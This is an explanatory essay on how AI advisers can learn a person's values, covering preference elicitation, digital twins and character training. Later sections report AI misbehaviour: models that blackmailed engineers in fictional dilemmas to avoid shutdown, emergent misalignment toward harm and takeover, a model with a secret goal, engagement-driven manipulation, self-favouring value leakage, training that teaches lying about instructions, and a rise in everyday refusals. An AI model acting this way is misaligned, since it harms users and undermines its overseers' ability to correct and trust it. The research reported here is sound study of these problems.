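Experiments with human judges are rare. Shenfeld and colleagues showed 28 volunteers 30 prompts each, with two replies per prompt. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, one reply came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adjusted to those weights, and the volunteers didn't know that the task had changed. They preferred the adjusted reply 67% of the time (95% interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The volunteers never saw replies adjusted to somebody else's weights, so part of the gain may come from changes that most people would have liked.

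On this evidence, an assistant can learn something about a new user's taste in replies from five to fifty choices. For real people rather than simulated ones, accuracy is about one to ten points higher than with a pooled model, and the later study supports the low end.

### What the newer models add

A system has much less reason to be sure of a person's values after three consistent choices than after nineteen. VRF therefore represents each person as a distribution that narrows as she makes more choices. It compares this distribution with a set of shared ones to obtain her weights, and during training it gives less influence to predictions on which the base functions disagree. On PRISM, this cut the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy by 68% compared with the pooled model. For a system that gives advice, better calibration may matter more than the extra 1.4 points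 of accuracy, because the system can ask another question before recommending anything when its confidence is low.

Other systems try to learn more from a small number of choices. *P-GenRM* (2026) groups users' preferences into prototypes, so that it can draw on similar users' preferences when a new user has given little feedback. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains the initial personal weights so that a little feedback moves them in a useful direction.

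A more common shortcut is to paste a person's past comparisons into the prompt and let the reward model infer her taste from them. Wang and colleagues tested whether models do this. For predictions that were correct, they swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on the person's past comparisons and ran the model again. The altered history described someone with the opposite taste, yet only 14% of the predictions changed. The models were using the history in some way, because adding it raised accuracy on one training set from about 49% to more than 97%. But on new pairs from the same benchmark, accuracy was only 52% to 53%. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to rely on clues such as which questions a user had asked before.

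The proposed remedy is to encode each comparison in a small set of weights. The chosen reply moves these weights in one direction and the rejected reply moves them in the other, so swapping the labels exactly reverses the effect on later scores. With this method, 78% of predictions changed when the labels were swapped, and accuracy on the helpful-or-honest test reached 75%. All the users were simulated, and the reward models had only 0.5 to 1 billion weights. A much larger language model might follow the labels better, but anyone who puts past choices in a prompt could easily run the swap test.

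### Choosing the next question

People will answer only so many questions, so it matters which ones the system asks. A common approach is to pick the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about the person. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no answer with probability *p* of "yes" is measured in bits:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

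The expected gain is the current uncertainty about the answer minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the system knew the person's type.

Suppose the woman is equally likely to put career first or family first. The system could ask whether she would give up a free weekend each month for a faster promotion, or whether she likes advice in short paragraphs.

| Question | "Yes" among career-first people | "Yes" among family-first people | Uncertainty about the answer now | Uncertainty if the type were known | Expected gain |
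|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekends for promotion | 90% | 10% | 1.000 bits | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Short paragraphs | 60% | 50% | 0.993 bits | 0.985 bits | 0.007 bits |

If she says yes to the question about weekends, the probability that she puts career first rises from 50% to 90%, compared with about 55% if she says yes to the one about paragraphs. Her answer to the second question is almost as hard to predict as her answer to the first, but mostly for reasons unrelated to her type. A system that always asked the question whose answer it could least predict could waste many questions like the second.

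Poddar and colleagues chose questions by information gain in simulated control tasks where a robot had to infer what its user wanted. The robot performed as well with half as many questions. Shenfeld and colleagues use a related rule. Their system finds the combination of weights that earlier answers have left most uncertain, then generates two replies that differ as much as possible along it. With 15 answers, it performed as well as it did with more than 40 answers to randomly chosen questions.

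These savings depend on the model of people being roughly right. The calculation above assumes that the woman is one of two types. If she would gladly give up her weekends but never her father's hospital appointments, her answer about weekends will make the system confident in a wrong conclusion about her. It will then be unlikely to ask about the appointments.

A language model can widen the range of questions by writing them itself. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) calls this generative active task elicitation. The model holds an open-ended conversation with the user, asks whatever questions seem useful, and uses the answers in later decisions. The paper argues that this helps with the gaps people leave when they write their own instructions, since they don't fully know their own preferences. It also argues that the method helps with the limits of ready-made examples,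 because comparing them covers only what they contain. A model could ask the woman what would have to be in place for her father before she felt able to leave, which no pair of stock replies would bring up.

Questions like this lose some of the advantage of choices, because her answer is again a description of herself. A fluent question may also be uninformative, like the one about paragraphs. One remedy is to have the language model propose many questions and a statistical model pick the one with the highest expected gain. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) belongs to this line of work, which combines the older mathematics of choosing questions with language models that can phrase them.

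### Opposite values can produce the same behaviour

Better questions and more data would not be enough to infer a person's values from her choices alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot show what a person values, even if an observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

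They divide a person into two parts. The reward function *R* states how much she values each action in each situation. The planner *p* is everything that turns those values into behaviour, including her reasoning, habits and mistakes. Her behaviour π is the result of applying one to the other:

*p*(*R*) = π

An observer sees only π and has to work out both *p* and *R*. For any behaviour and any reward function whatever, some planner connects the two. Now define −*p* as the planner that treats every reward function as if it were its opposite, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Applying it to the opposite values gives

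−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

A person with the opposite values who also makes the opposite mistakes therefore behaves in exactly the same way.

The same thing happens in the Bradley-Terry model if we multiply the score gap by a number *b* that measures how closely the person's choices follow her values. The woman takes the job 90% of the time if the gap is 2.2 in favour of the job and *b* = 1, but also if the gap is 2.2 in favour of staying and *b* = −1. The usual formula avoids the problem by setting *b* to 1, which assumes that people tend to choose what they value more.

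Suppose she takes the job, works late and visits her father twice a year. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument allows all of these explanations:

| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Her career more than her family | She mostly picks what serves her values |
| Her family more than her career | She reliably picks what serves her values worst |
| Nothing at all | She follows a fixed pattern of behaviour |
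| Whatever she happens to be doing at each moment | She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

Most people would reject the last three as far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann find that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, doesn't justify this. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the ordinary one, because it needs little more than two added minus signs. The explanation on which she values nothing needs only a program that reproduces her behaviour, and every other explanation must be able to do that too.

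A realistic account is probably longer than that, because it would have to record how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. For example, it would have to record why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This last part of the argument is a conjecture supported by examples. The results on simplicity also depend on choosing a reasonable programming language.

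If a value model only has to predict which reply the woman will pick, it doesn't matter which of the four explanations it uses, because they all give the same answer. Accuracy figures for reward models measure this kind of prediction, so they can't show that a model has found someone's values. But an agent that acts for her, or an adviser meant to help her choose better than she would alone, has to separate her aims from her errors. Armstrong and Mindermann show that without any assumption about how she errs, every policy the agent could follow might fall short of her true interests by at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

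### Assumptions that could settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. The researchers call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small number of them, together with enough data, would be enough to infer a person's values from their choices.

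The Bradley-Terry model offers one possible account of how choices relate to values, but it allows only for random errors. Suppose the woman wants to phone her father every evening but is too tired on 80% of them. The fitted model will score not phoning higher than phoning by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. Another year of data would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it, because tiredness always biases her choices against phoning.

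A richer model can include particular weaknesses, such as short-sighted planning. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work that inferred people's preferences together with biases of this kind. If the woman happily books next month's visits and then cancels them on the day, such a model can explain both as the result of a steady concern for her father and a weakness for whatever is most comfortable now. But this explanation depends on assuming that the booking expresses her values and the cancellation doesn't. She might equally be booking visits to feel like a good daughter and cancelling them because she would rather work.

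She may be able to settle this by saying which of the two she regrets. Formally, her statement is one more piece of behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too. It becomes evidence only if we also assume that people usually mean what they say about themselves. That is a more modest assumption than that every cancelled visit shows what she wants, but it brings back the problems of self-description. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's assessments of their own values changed with trivial details such as the order of the questions.

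## The case for imitating the whole person

The woman's description of herself may flatter her, and her choices fit several sets of values. Supporters of imitation think both kinds of evidence also leave out too much. A profile of nineteen scores doesn't record the year without work that makes her wary of turning down a good job. They would give a language model as much of her record as possible and have it answer as she would. The result is a digital twin, and an agent negotiating her contract could ask it whether she would give up salary for more days near her father.

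With this approach, nobody has to decide in advance which facts about her count as values. The model can use anything in the record that helps to predict her answer. It has also learned a great deal about people in general from pretraining, so the record only has to supply what is particular to her.

### Two hours of interview in a prompt

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this idea. The researchers built twins of 1,052 adults in the United States. Each participant talked for two hours with an AI interviewer, which asked for their life story and their views on current issues, and made up follow-up questions. The researchers borrowed the interview script from a sociology project to avoid tailoring it to their own tests. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words.

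To create a twin, the researchers pasted the whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate the person, without changing its weights. Participants and twins then took the same 44-item personality test and answered the same 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour. They also played five economic games, which involved choices such as whether to keep a sum or share it with a stranger. The human players could win real money.

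People don't always agree with themselves, so the participants took all the tests again two weeks later. The researchers used this second round to calculate what they call normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = share of the person's answers that the twin matches ÷ share of those answers that the person repeats two weeks later

Suppose the woman answers 100 questions and repeats 80 of her answers two weeks later. If her twin matches 68 of the original answers, its normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 0.85. Personality and the games are scored as numbers on a scale, so for those the researchers divided correlations in the same way.

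| Test | Twin and person | Person and self, two weeks later | Normalised score | Normalised score of a twin built from the person's other test answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 68.85% of answers match | 81.25% of answers match | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Big Five personality traits | correlation 0.78 | correlation 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Economic games | correlation 0.66 | correlation 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.31 |

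(For personality, 0.78 divided by 0.95 is 0.82. The reported 0.80 is probably an average of each person's own ratio. The last column comes from a random sample of 100 participants.)

### What the 85% means

The 85% often quoted from this study is the normalised score. The twins matched about 69% of the survey answers, and random guessing would have matched 27%.

A normalised score can also exceed 1. Suppose the woman has a 70% chance of saying yes each time she is asked a yes-or-no question. Her answers on two occasions will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A twin that always says yes will match her 70% of the time, which gives a normalised score of 1.21. So a score of 0.85 doesn't show that the twins were within 15 points of the best possible result.

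The comparison with simpler twins is more informative. A twin given only the person's age, gender, race and politics scored 0.71 on the survey, and one given a paragraph the person had written about themselves scored 0.70. A score of 0.71 is a raw accuracy of about 58%, so two hours of interview added about 11 correct answers in every 100. The interview also made the twins less dependent on political stereotypes. The gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted political groups fell from 12.35 points to 7.85.

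Two further experiments complicate the argument for keeping the whole record. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, the survey score fell only to 0.79. When they had a language model turn each transcript into bullet points, which removed the person's way of speaking but kept the facts, the twins scored 0.83. So a summary, which the person could read and correct, kept nearly all of the accuracy on survey questions. What only a full transcript preserves may matter more for other tasks, but these experiments didn't show that.

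The games are the closest of these tests to real decisions, because the players had money at stake. In the games, the twins' average error did not differ detectably whether they had the interview transcript, the paragraph or only the demographics. The twins also took part in five social science experiments. They reproduced the four effects that appeared among the human participants, but exaggerated them. In a study of how power influences trust, the effect was about nine times as large among the twins as among the people they represented. An adviser with this fault might correctly identify which considerations influence the woman but greatly overestimate their effect on her.

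The researchers have since revised the paper and repeated the analysis with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. They removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled questions in the interview, since a twin could answer those by repeating what the participant had already said. They still found that the twins play the economic games too rationally. In the revision, they also disclose that three of them have co-founded a company that develops simulations of human behaviour.

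*Identity from the Outside* (2026), a framework for research on AI copies of people, treats the study as the strongest evidence so far that a model can match a particular individual. It also calls the evidence narrow, because the study only compared recorded answers. Nobody who knew the participants talked to the twins, and nobody followed the twins over time. Digital twins have done less well in later tests on other tasks.

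### Life stories written by base models

The original twins ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had post-trained to be a helpful assistant. *User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) argues that such a model is the wrong starting point for imitating anyone. Post-training has narrowed the base model's many voices, including rude, confused and evasive ones, to one polite and cooperative speaker. If a researcher asks the assistant to play a person, it produces its own version of how that person ought to behave.

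Kang's alternative is to give a base model a life story and let it continue in the same voice. The stories are inventions of the base model itself, and the method works as follows:

1. The base model receives an open request such as "Tell me about yourself" and writes a life story in the first person. Repeating this yields thousands of different narrators.
2. The researchers question each narrator about age, education, income and other traits, and record the probability of each answer.
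3. They match each real survey respondent to a narrator. The strength of a match is the product of the probabilities that the narrator has each of the respondent's traits.
4. The base model reads the chosen story, followed by the survey questions, and answers as its narrator.

Suppose the woman is a graduate aged 50. If a narrator is female with probability 0.9, in her age group with probability 0.5 and a graduate with probability 0.8, the strength of the match is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. On three Pew Research Center surveys, base models given life stories came closer to the real spread of opinion than earlier ways of assigning a persona. In later experiments, Kang used longer, interview-style stories, with questions from the sociology project that also supplied Park and colleagues' script.

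The method represents populations through fictional narrators. A story matched to the woman would describe someone of her age and education, but the father in it would be invented. To imitate her in particular, a researcher would have to use her own story instead.

Kang's comparison of base and post-trained models applies to any kind of twin. In it, seven open models, each in both versions, wrote a human speaker's next turn in a conversation. One measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely continuations a model seems to be choosing between at each step. It is low when the model assigns high probability to real human text. On Reddit conversations, perplexity was about 13 for the base version of Qwen3-14B and about 86 for the version post-trained with reinforcement learning. The difference was much smaller for a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, with 11 for the base version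 and 13 for the post-trained one.

Kang also had the models play travellers who were planning a trip with an assistant. When the assistant opened by asking how the traveller was, the human said they were fine, while a post-trained model immediately listed its preferences for the trip. Across the models tested, the post-trained versions mentioned preferences three to seven times as often per turn as humans or base models did. A twin with this habit would mention the woman's devotion to her father in every conversation.

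These experiments test whether a model sounds like people in general, so they don't measure how well it predicts one person's judgements. The survey results show that a post-trained model can predict those judgements fairly well. Kang also has the base model write several candidate replies and a post-trained model pick one without rewriting it, which keeps most of the base model's variety.

### A twin that keeps learning

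The twins described so far change only when someone edits the prompt. In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern Branwen (2026) proposes a twin that learns from its owner for as long as she uses it. Branwen is a writer who has experimented with using language models to imitate himself since GPT-2. He calls the owner the "principal", economists' term for someone an agent represents. The twin would draft what she would have written, direct other AI agents on her behalf and screen her messages for scams, while she decided what was worth doing. Branwen argues that she could trust it because it would have her aims, whereas a company's chatbot serves the company's interests.

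The proposal combines several techniques:

1. Start from a model whose pretraining was as varied as possible, so that it has no single character of its own.
2. Collect the principal's emails, chats, notes and past sessions in one log, in order of time, and train the model to predict it. The log would also make it possible to retrain the twin on a better model later.
3. Each time new text enters the log, train the model on it. This is called dynamic evaluation. Some older, general text goes into the mix so that the model doesn't lose its other skills.
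4. Keep several separately trained versions of the twin, known as an ensemble, and compare their predictions. If they disagree about what the principal would want, ask her.
5. Train on her answer, so that she doesn't have to give it twice.
6. In spare time, have the model write summaries, paraphrases and commentary on the log, and train on those too.

An ensemble can distinguish a twin's lack of evidence from the person's own indecision. Suppose the agent negotiating the woman's contract must predict whether she would accept one working weekend a month. If three versions of her twin put the probability at 95%, 90% and 10%, the average is 65%, and the disagreement suggests that the log has too little evidence to predict her answer. If all three put it at 65%, the average is the same, but the matching estimates suggest that she is torn. Asking her is likely to improve the twin more in the first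 case.

The method works less well when all the versions share the same gap. If her log never mentions her father's hospital appointments, every version may confidently accept a contract that clashes with them. Branwen expects the principal to answer many questions at first, and later only a few hard ones each day. He warns that a twin that never asks questions is badly calibrated or incompetent.

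Parts of the design rest on earlier research, but the proposal contains no test of the whole.

| Part of the proposal | Support that Branwen cites | What would still need testing |
|---|---|---|
| Training on each new piece of text | It was the standard way to improve the predictions of language models in the 2010s, and it works on current architectures | Whether the twin then makes the decisions its principal would make |
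| Mixing in old text | Studies in which large models kept earlier skills with a little repetition | Whether this holds over years of one person's data |
| Asking when the ensemble disagrees | Ensembles give good estimates of uncertainty in neural networks | Whether disagreement reveals mistakes about someone's values |
| Training on summaries and paraphrases | They help models use facts they learned in training | Whether they help with values as well as facts |
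| Resistance to hostile instructions in emails and web pages | None; Branwen presents it as speculation | Whether a twin with a fixed owner is harder to trick |

Continual training is expensive. By Branwen's rule of thumb, a model needs about three times as much computation to learn from a text as to read it. Three versions of a twin would then take nine times as much computation as one fixed model of the same size (he says "more than six"). He thinks a smaller model could offset part of the increase, and designers should budget more than $1,000 a month.

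### Could a long prompt do the same?

Branwen argues that prompting a frozen chatbot, one whose weights no longer change, cannot produce such a twin. One reason, which Kang also gives, is that post-training leaves the model with a character that shows through any role. He reports that GPT-3 seemed to understand him better in 2020 than GPT-5.5 Pro did in 2026, even though the newer model is far more capable and has access to millions more words of his writing.

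He also thinks prompts have limits. Even a very long one can't contain everything someone has read and written, and a system that searches an archive for relevant passages will miss those its queries don't cover. More fundamentally, he thinks the examples in a prompt work by helping a model find a solution it learned in pretraining. If nothing in pretraining resembles the way the woman weighs her obligations, more examples of it won't help much.

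Finally, a frozen model doesn't retain what it is told from one conversation to the next. Suppose the woman spends an hour explaining why her father's appointments come before any meeting. Her explanation doesn't change the weights, so the next conversation starts without it unless someone saves it as a note. Each note takes up space in the prompt, and the model can misapply it in situations it wasn't written for.

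The evidence only partly supports him. Park and colleagues' twins were frozen chatbots with a prompt of a few thousand words, and they predicted survey answers well. A prompt can also be updated as the person changes. In *PersonaTwin*, Chen, Lalor and colleagues (2025) built prompts for more than 8,500 people in a healthcare dataset and updated them with each person's own answers. When a new statement contradicts an old one, the new one takes priority and the old one is kept but marked as possibly out of date. They report that the twins' replies came close to those of twins that had seen the real answers. However, they measured this by text similarity, which can be high even for opposite statements such as "I trust my doctor" and "I don't trust my doctor".

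Much of Branwen's own evidence comes from trying to get good writing out of chatbots. He found that, from about mid-2025, they wrote much better when he made them brainstorm, criticise and revise at length. Some of the failures he describes may therefore come from too little of this work, which a better prompt can correct. He also accepts that models often learn less from training on a text than from reading it in the prompt, which is why his design needs the paraphrases and commentary. His argument is most convincing for an agent that works for someone over years and has to remember thousands of corrections.

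A prototype could help settle this. In summer 2026, Branwen set out to make a "Gwern Branwen Transformer" by training an existing model with fewer than 100 billion parameters on about a gigabyte of his own text, including chat logs with over a million of his messages and about five million words from his website. He planned to measure how well the model predicts recent comments that he had kept out of training. He also planned to give it a one-sentence description of an essay and see whether he could publish the result without heavy revision. *Guardian Angels* describes the plan but gives no results.

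Even a success would need careful interpretation, because Branwen would be both the subject and the main judge, and he has founded a company to develop the idea. Much of his work is also already in language models' pretraining data, which is not the case for most people. Finally, a model may predict his comments well by learning his vocabulary and favourite subjects, but the proposal depends on the model learning what he would decide.

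### People who have written very little

Most people don't have a gigabyte of their own writing, but Branwen thinks they may not need it. He believes the main differences in personality and moral values could fit into a few thousand bits, given a model that already understands people in general. The results from partly deleted transcripts give this some support, since a fifth of an interview was enough for a score of 0.79 on the survey. Ordinary records are also an inefficient source, because most days are predictable and few raise a hard question.

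The difficulty is to find the questions that reveal most. A standard personality test asks everyone the same things in the same order, whatever is already known about them. If we simply tell a chatbot to interview someone, it may copy the questions a stereotypical therapist would ask. In a companion essay, *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys*, Branwen proposes to teach a model to interview well:

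1. Collect data from people who have each taken many psychological tests, and label every question and answer with a number that identifies the respondent.
2. Train a language model on these records, so that it can predict a respondent's answers and also guess from the answers who the respondent is.
3. For each respondent, search for the order of questions that lets the model identify them soonest.
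4. Train the model on these efficient sequences as examples of good interviews.

The search scores each question by how much the answer raises the model's confidence in the right identity:

gain = log₂ P(right person | answers including the new one) − log₂ P(right person | earlier answers)

Suppose there are 1,024 respondents and the model assigns each the same probability of being the woman. If a quarter of them would answer a question as she does, her answer leaves 256 candidates and provides 2 bits of information. Five such answers would single her out if the questions are unrelated and everyone answers consistently. The average gain over all possible answers is the expected information gain, which is used to choose questions for reward models.

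So far the interviewer can ask only questions from existing tests. To remove this limit, Branwen proposes that the model invent respondents, give each a new number, and simulate their answers to any question. The same search would then find informative sequences of new questions, and training on those sequences should teach the model to write its own questions.

This proposal also has no reported test, and both stages have a weakness. In the first stage, the answer that best identifies someone may have little to do with what she values. It may also be unstable, since Park and colleagues' participants changed almost a fifth of their survey answers within two weeks. In the second stage, the model learns which questions distinguish the people it has generated. If all the devoted daughters it generates feel the same about moving away, the interviewer has no reason to ask the woman how she feels.

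### Copying a person's faults

An accurate twin also reproduces mistakes. If the woman is usually too tired to phone her father, her twin will learn that she doesn't phone. An agent that relied on the twin to plan her evenings would then leave no time for the call. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies in full, because a twin learns the behaviour that values and errors produce together.

Branwen replies that the twin should produce what its principal would produce, "but with higher quality". It can read more, consider more options and revise more often than she has time for. This deals with faults that come from haste or lack of effort, but not with prejudice or wishful thinking, which a more diligent twin might only express more persuasively. Branwen doesn't want the developer to correct these. He wants the twin to be free to be as rude or unconventional as its principal, and he regards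 any outside attempt to improve her through the twin as a breach of what he calls mental sovereignty.

Any correction therefore has to come from the principal. Branwen gives her the job of developing her own ideals, so that the twin has something worth learning. When the twin is unsure what is good, it asks her. If the woman told it that she regrets the missed calls, it would train on that answer and start to protect her evenings, giving her description of herself more weight than the record of what she did.

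## The case for building shared values into the model's own character

A digital twin inherits the woman's prejudices and wishful thinking along with her priorities, and only she can correct them. Other researchers would start with the adviser. They think good values matter most in the AI's own character, and that a model of each user is secondary.

One argument for building shared values into the model's character is that a value profile does little good if the adviser using it is dishonest. An assistant trained to please could search the woman's profile for the reasons to leave that she most wants to hear. An honest and attentive one would ask who is going to take her father to hospital, even without a profile. Good character also helps users who have never filled in a questionnaire.

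Shared values don't settle her decision, because honest and caring people could disagree about whether she should go. The adviser still has to find out what matters to her. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Open Character Training* that character traits like curiosity and open-mindedness might also make an assistant better at adapting to its user, though they didn't test this.

### Training examples as evidence about a character

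Developers can only build good values into a character if they know how training changes one. Marks and colleagues base their answer on what they call the persona selection model, their view that post-training refines one character, the Assistant, out of many. For any training example, they recommend asking what sort of character would give this response to this prompt. Training on the example then makes the Assistant more like that character. In the strictest version of the idea, training follows Bayes' rule:

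P(character | example) ∝ P(character) × P(response | prompt, character)

Suppose a model starts with a 90% probability that the Assistant is a careful adviser and a 10% probability that it is a careless one. The training example is a dangerously wrong answer to a medical question, which the careful adviser would give 1% of the time and the careless one 50% of the time. Multiplying each adviser's starting probability by its chance of giving that answer yields 0.009 for the careful adviser and 0.05 for the careless one, so the probability of the careless adviser rises to about 85%. The model would then be more likely to give careless advice about jobs and pensions too, although the example involved neither.

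The prompt matters as much as the response. If the prompt asks for a wrong answer, perhaps as an exercise for medical students, both advisers would give one, so the probabilities hardly change. Developers use this in inoculation prompting, where they reword training prompts to openly request the unwanted behaviour. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which encourages acting rather than bullying.

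The account also matters for ordinary training decisions. A developer who wants the assistant to keep its instructions confidential could train it to say that it doesn't know what they are, or that it can't disclose them. Both replies keep the secret, but the first is a lie, so Marks and colleagues predict that training on it would make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

### How much the Assistant persona explains

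Some of the evidence comes from models that picked up a trait without seeing it demonstrated. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German, but gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German.

Assistants also behave in ways that are easier to explain if they are characters in a text than if they are products of post-training. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When researchers began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a reference to its secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock goal in stories about AI takeover, and it is hard to see how post-training could have rewarded it.

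Research on activations also supports this case. Lu and colleagues found a direction in a model's activations that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. This direction already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. They also found that emotional conversations can move a model away from the Assistant's usual position and make it behave out of character more often. That is a concern for personal advice, because a conversation about leaving an ageing father is likely to be emotional.

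Marks and colleagues admit that this evidence may flatter their theory. Current methods may be better at detecting concepts that a model learned in pretraining than new ones that it acquired later. They are also unsure whether anything besides the persona drives behaviour, and they describe a range of possibilities:

- On the "operating system" view, the model only runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the characters in it.
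- On the "router" view, post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses between characters and can pursue an aim that none of them has.
- On the "shoggoth" view, which takes its name from a fictional monster, the model has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask.

If developers trained an assistant to keep users talking, the router could learn to show the woman a sympathetic friend one evening and a worrier the next, depending on which held her attention. Each character might be sincere, so studying the characters' values would not reveal the problem.

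A coin-toss experiment shows how hard it is to decide between these views. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message in which a coin would determine whether Claude got a task it likes or a harmful one it dislikes, and had the model finish the message. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the outcome it preferred an 88% probability and the other 1%, while its base model typically gave each about half. The Assistant's preferences influenced the text even though the user was the speaker. Marks and colleagues say this could mean that the Assistant's traits leak into everything the model writes, or that the model itself has acquired preferences.

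### How a written constitution becomes a character

If a model can learn a character from a description, developers can write down the one they want. In January 2026, Anthropic released *Claude's constitution*, which describes the character it wants its assistant to have. The company hopes the document will help AI "embody the best in humanity". Willison (2026) puts its length at over 35,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. He also notes that an earlier version had leaked, and that Amanda Askell of Anthropic had confirmed it was part of Claude's training.

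*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training that followed the discovery that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's companion post of the same name reports that training on very similar dilemmas greatly reduced the blackmail but didn't improve behaviour on a broader assessment. Demonstrations of good behaviour were often insufficient, but documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably improved alignment even though they looked nothing like the tests.

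One reason may be that a demonstration doesn't show which value lies behind it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before fine-tuning them on examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the documents. Armstrong and Mindermann identified the same difficulty in people, whose behaviour can fit several sets of values. With a model, the developer can explain the intended values in writing.

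Companies disclose few details of how they train character, so the clearest account comes from Maiya and colleagues, who published their whole method:

1. The researchers write a constitution of about ten statements in the first person. The one for a humorous assistant includes a willingness to joke about its own imperfections.
2. A teacher model reads the constitution and answers many prompts in character. The model they want to train answers the same prompts without it.
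3. Direct preference optimisation trains this second model to favour the teacher's answers over its own. The researchers call this stage distillation.
4. The trained model then writes about its own character and values, producing 10,000 texts, and holds 2,000 conversations with itself.
5. The researchers train it on these 12,000 texts, which add details that the constitution leaves out.

They gave eleven characters to each of three small models. Two of these would probably advise the woman differently. The "loving" assistant validates feelings and offers gentle support, while the "flourishing" one tells hard truths and puts humanity's flourishing first. Even though both seem to have good values, whoever chooses between their constitutions has already influenced the advice she gets.

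To test how deep the characters went, the researchers told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves, then used a classifier to predict the character from each reply. Models given a character only in their prompt often reverted to an ordinary helpful assistant. The fully trained models were, on average, the most likely to stay in character. In a harder test, the original model wrote the first reply of a conversation and the trained model had to continue. The scores below are F1 scores, where 1 means the classifier identified every character correctly.

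| Model | After distillation only | After the full method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

These results show that the characters are stable, but not that they are good, since the same method produced a malicious assistant that hides bad advice behind apparent helpfulness. The training may also make models less accurate. Maiya and colleagues report notable losses of ability only for the malicious character, but in their results the Qwen version of the truth-telling "flourishing" assistant fell from 54.7% to 47.9% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. All three models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and results may differ for much larger models.

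### When narrow training changes the whole character

Emergent misalignment is among the strongest evidence that training acts on character. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world, though the training examples mentioned neither. According to the persona selection model, this happens because someone who would sabotage code without being asked is more likely to be malicious in general, so training on such examples shifts the model toward a malicious character. In support of this explanation, a later study of GPT-4o found that the internal feature that most strongly controlled the misalignment was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters.

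The finding also suggests a risk in relying on character. If a developer accidentally rewards careless answers in one subject, the model may give the woman worse advice about her family, and nothing in her value profile would show why.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, they replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. When the added conversations were all about health, the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health.

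The improvement depended on the rewards. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement. The training also made the model somewhat more cautious, and refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

However, the same paper gives a reason not to treat character as a single quantity. If one good or bad character governed everything a model did, a model that did well on one alignment test should usually do well on the others. Across a range of OpenAI models, the average correlation between tests was only 0.107, which is more than chance would produce but still low. This suggests that a model can be honest and still cheat at programming, although unreliable tests could also lower the correlation.

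A model's character can also include unintended loyalties. Qureshi summarises an interview about what he calls value leakage with Owain Evans, one of the researchers who reported emergent misalignment. Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst when the user said they might invest in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. If the woman's job offer came from the company that built her assistant, she would have reason to get a second opinion about the offer.

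### Whether character survives further training

Developers usually keep training a model on tasks such as mathematics and programming after they have begun shaping its character, and this can undo the earlier work. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well, another on the same number about AIs that behaved badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

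The versions still differed on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. On more realistic conversations, the first two scored about the same overall and slightly above the third. No two versions differed significantly on tasks where the model acted as an agent. The researchers suggest that both sets of documents may have made alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of what the AIs in them did. These documents told stories about AIs in general, so a constitution written for a particular assistant might have a more lasting effect.

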